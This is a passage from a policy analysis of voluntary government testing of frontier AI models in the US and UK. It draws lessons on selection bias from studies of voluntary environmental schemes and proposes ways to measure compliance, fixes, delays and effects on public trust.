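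| Requirement | Meaning | UK AISI's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that those affected could accept | Strained | Ministers created it without a law and narrowed its remit |
| Accountability | Visible conduct, a duty to explain it, and consequences | Adequate | Published reports and parliamentary scrutiny |
| Corrigibility | Outside power to correct or stop an AI system | Failing | It cannot compel access, require changes or block a release |
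| Non-domination | Affected people can challenge decisions | Strained | Companies can withdraw cooperation at any time |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that works | Adequate | It shares its tools and coordinates with other institutes |
| Resilience | Ability to keep working under stress | Strained | It has no legal basis, and nothing would replace it |

The failing grade follows directly from UK AISI's lack of legal powers, which few people would dispute. The grade for accountability is more debatable because it rests mainly on how well Parliament and the public can watch the institute. A second rater who looked instead at whether the institute can hold developers to account could give it a failing grade by Rost's own criteria, because it cannot impose any consequences on them. Rost also points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company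 refuses early access, which is one reason compliance is hard to measure.

Rost says his ratings assess the design of schemes, not their performance. For example, he gives companies' own voluntary commitments a better grade for corrigibility than he gives UK AISI, because a company can correct its own models. But companies keep that ability when UK AISI tests their models, so the institute's lower grade doesn't mean that testing makes correction harder. Rost also developed the framework himself, and he asks for independent raters to check his work.

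### Who joins, and why it matters

Comparing companies that take part in a scheme with those that don't can mislead because of a problem called selection. Careful developers may be the ones who join, and their models would have fewer flaws than other companies' models even if the tests achieved nothing.

The table uses invented numbers. Before the scheme, careful developers leave two serious flaws in each model and careless ones leave six.

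| Who joins | What testing really does | Flaws per model, members | Flaws per model, non-members | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | Nothing | 2 | 6 | Testing prevents four flaws |
| Careless developers | Prevents one flaw | 5 | 2 | Testing causes three flaws |

The gap between members and non-members is the effect of testing plus the gap that would have existed without it. If careful developers join, their models could have four fewer flaws than non-members' models even though testing had no effect. If careless developers join, their models could have four more flaws than non-members' models without testing and three more with it, so members would still look worse even though testing helped.

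Wang and colleagues found a gap of this kind. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they would probably have scored well without it. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which have more money and staff for safety work than most of the other signatories.

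### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied selection for much longer in voluntary environmental schemes. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution, and a programme to use less office paper could have satisfied the requirement to reduce waste. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short by the time of the best-known study.

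That study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), covers 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. American law required these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox had data on both members and non-members. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

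The companies that joined were larger and better known than others in their industry, and they also polluted more. In AI testing, people usually suspect the opposite, that the safer companies volunteer. A polluting company had more to gain from the scheme's reputation, and could point to its membership if something went wrong.

Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox think the likely reason is free riding, in which a company benefits from other members' efforts without making its own. If the public judges the industry as a whole and nobody checks individual members, a company can benefit from the scheme's reputation without paying for cleaner production.

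The result is open to doubt. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left after the scheme began (membership rose only from 130 to 160), so this comparison relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them appear to pollute more. The study did not cover accidents or workers' safety, where the scheme might have done more good.

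The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. An evaluator who looked only at members before and after 1990 might have credited Responsible Care with a large improvement that was also happening elsewhere. But a comparison with non-members can miss a benefit if the scheme puts pressure on them too. Improvement across the industry sped up after the scheme began, mostly among non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn attention to companies that stayed out.

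The industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping the scheme achieve its promise, which suggests that measuring the scheme helped to improve it.

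Government testing of AI differs from Responsible Care because outsiders examine the product. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. CAISI and UK AISI are informed outsiders but cannot impose penalties. Evaluators of AI schemes also lack anything like the chemical industry's public record of emissions, which covered companies whether or not they joined Responsible Care.

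### How much voluntary schemes achieve

Other studies of environmental schemes found mostly small effects. EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports research on more than 30,000 companies, in which non-participants performed 7.7 per cent better than participants. Much of that gap could have existed before companies joined if dirtier ones are more likely to take part, as in the chemical industry.

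*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) proposed assessing a voluntary scheme by multiplying the number of participants by the average effect on each. If 5 per cent of equally polluting companies join and each cuts its pollution by 10 per cent, the total falls by only 0.5 per cent. *Motivating Without Mandates*, a later review by Coglianese and Nash (2016), found that voluntary programmes had never attracted a large share of polluting companies, and that their effects, where researchers could detect any, were generally small. The programmes worked best when the government checked members' claims and could plausibly introduce binding rules. *Calling All Volunteers*, a handbook chapter on environmental self-regulation, concludes that monitoring and enforcement discourage free riding, and that most voluntary programmes have too little of either.

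Participation is much less of a problem for frontier AI, because nearly all the leading American developers already take part. The total effect therefore depends mainly on how much difference each test makes. Signing up more companies would add little unless they had dangerous models that nobody was testing.

### The American and British schemes on the four measures

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
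|---|---|---|
| Participation | Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Unknown: who has used the June 2026 order's process | Early access to almost every major Western frontier model, according to a minister. Unknown: the full list of models |
| Compliance | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Unknown: which models, and whether any promised model was missing | No access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Unknown: how many other models developers withheld |
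| Changes because of tests | OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Unknown: how many findings led to no change | OpenAI changed its product and retrained its classifiers. Unknown: what it would have fixed anyway |
| Effect on harm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect on trust | Trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 2025 to 2026. Unknown: whether testing slowed the fall | Unknown |
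| Effect on innovation | GPT-5.6 Sol began with a limited preview after officials saw it early. Unknown: total added delay | No reported delay to two OpenAI launches in 2025. Unknown: delay to other models |

Many of the gaps under participation and compliance would be easy to fill, because the testers and developers already have the information. Measuring the effects would take new research, some of which would have to begin before the rules next change.

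### Logs of access and fixes

Each testing body could keep a log with one entry per model. The entry would record when the developer finished training, when testers requested and received access, which version they received, and when the developer released the model. For each serious finding, it would also record when the testers reported it, when the developer fixed it, if it did, and whether testers had checked the fix. The log should include refusals, since a list of only completed tests would make cooperation look perfect.

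Before testing begins, the developer could give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about, so that it is possible to check whether the government's testers found anything new. Suppose the list has 30 flaws and the testers find 20, of which 12 are on the list. The other eight are new. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. The testers found 12 of the developer's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If they are equally good at finding other flaws, their 20 are 40 per cent of all the flaws, so the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 38, which leaves about 12 that nobody has found.

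Biologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. Both teams will probably tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so it is better treated as a minimum.

Every three months, testers could publish totals, such as how many serious findings developers had fixed before release (say, 45 of 60), without describing individual flaws. An outside auditor should check a sample of the entries, because companies may report selectively. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used legally required reports to study an American programme to reduce toxic emissions, because earlier research had found bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts.

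A lottery could help researchers estimate what would have happened without a test, which a log cannot show. CAISI is too small to examine every model in depth, but it could give all models a basic test and choose by lot which ones also get a month of deeper work. Researchers would then compare how many serious flaws outsiders report in the two groups during the first three months after release. Because the choice would be random, careful developers could not select themselves into the deeper test. With a dozen models in each group, however, only a large difference would be clear.

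### Release dates before and after a rule

To estimate how much delay a rule adds, researchers could measure the time between the end of training and release, before and after the rule takes effect, for models it covers and similar models it doesn't. Suppose the typical wait rises from 60 to 80 days for covered models and from 50 to 60 days for the others. If the wait for covered models would also have risen by 10 days without the rule, the rule added the other 10 days.

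The comparison should include every model that qualifies for testing, even if its developer declined. Including only volunteered models would reintroduce selection bias, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to refuse.

Evaluating the June 2026 order this way would be difficult because outsiders don't know which models it covers. An auditor with security clearance could do the calculation and publish only the averages. OpenAI's new internal tests and the export controls on Fable 5 also affected some of the most capable models that summer, so the covered models might have taken longer to reach the public even without the order. A future rule would be easier to study if the government announced its starting date well in advance and began recording release times before then.

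### Surveys that vary what people learn

A survey experiment like the one on framing could show how much publishing results affects trust. One group would read about a model with no mention of testing, another would read that a government had tested the model but kept the result secret, and a third would read a short summary of the result. Half of the third group would read a good result and half a bad one.

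If publication works as it should, people who read the good result will trust the model more than people who read the bad one. If both groups trust it more than people who heard nothing about a test, then hearing that a model was tested raises trust even when the result is bad. The responses of people who were told the result was secret would show whether a government can earn trust merely by announcing a test.

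Researchers should also observe what people do. They could let participants use the model to answer factual questions, some of which it gets wrong, and count how often participants check its answers. They could repeat the experiment with people who buy software for hospitals and banks, and also record whether these buyers ask to see the full test report before choosing a model.
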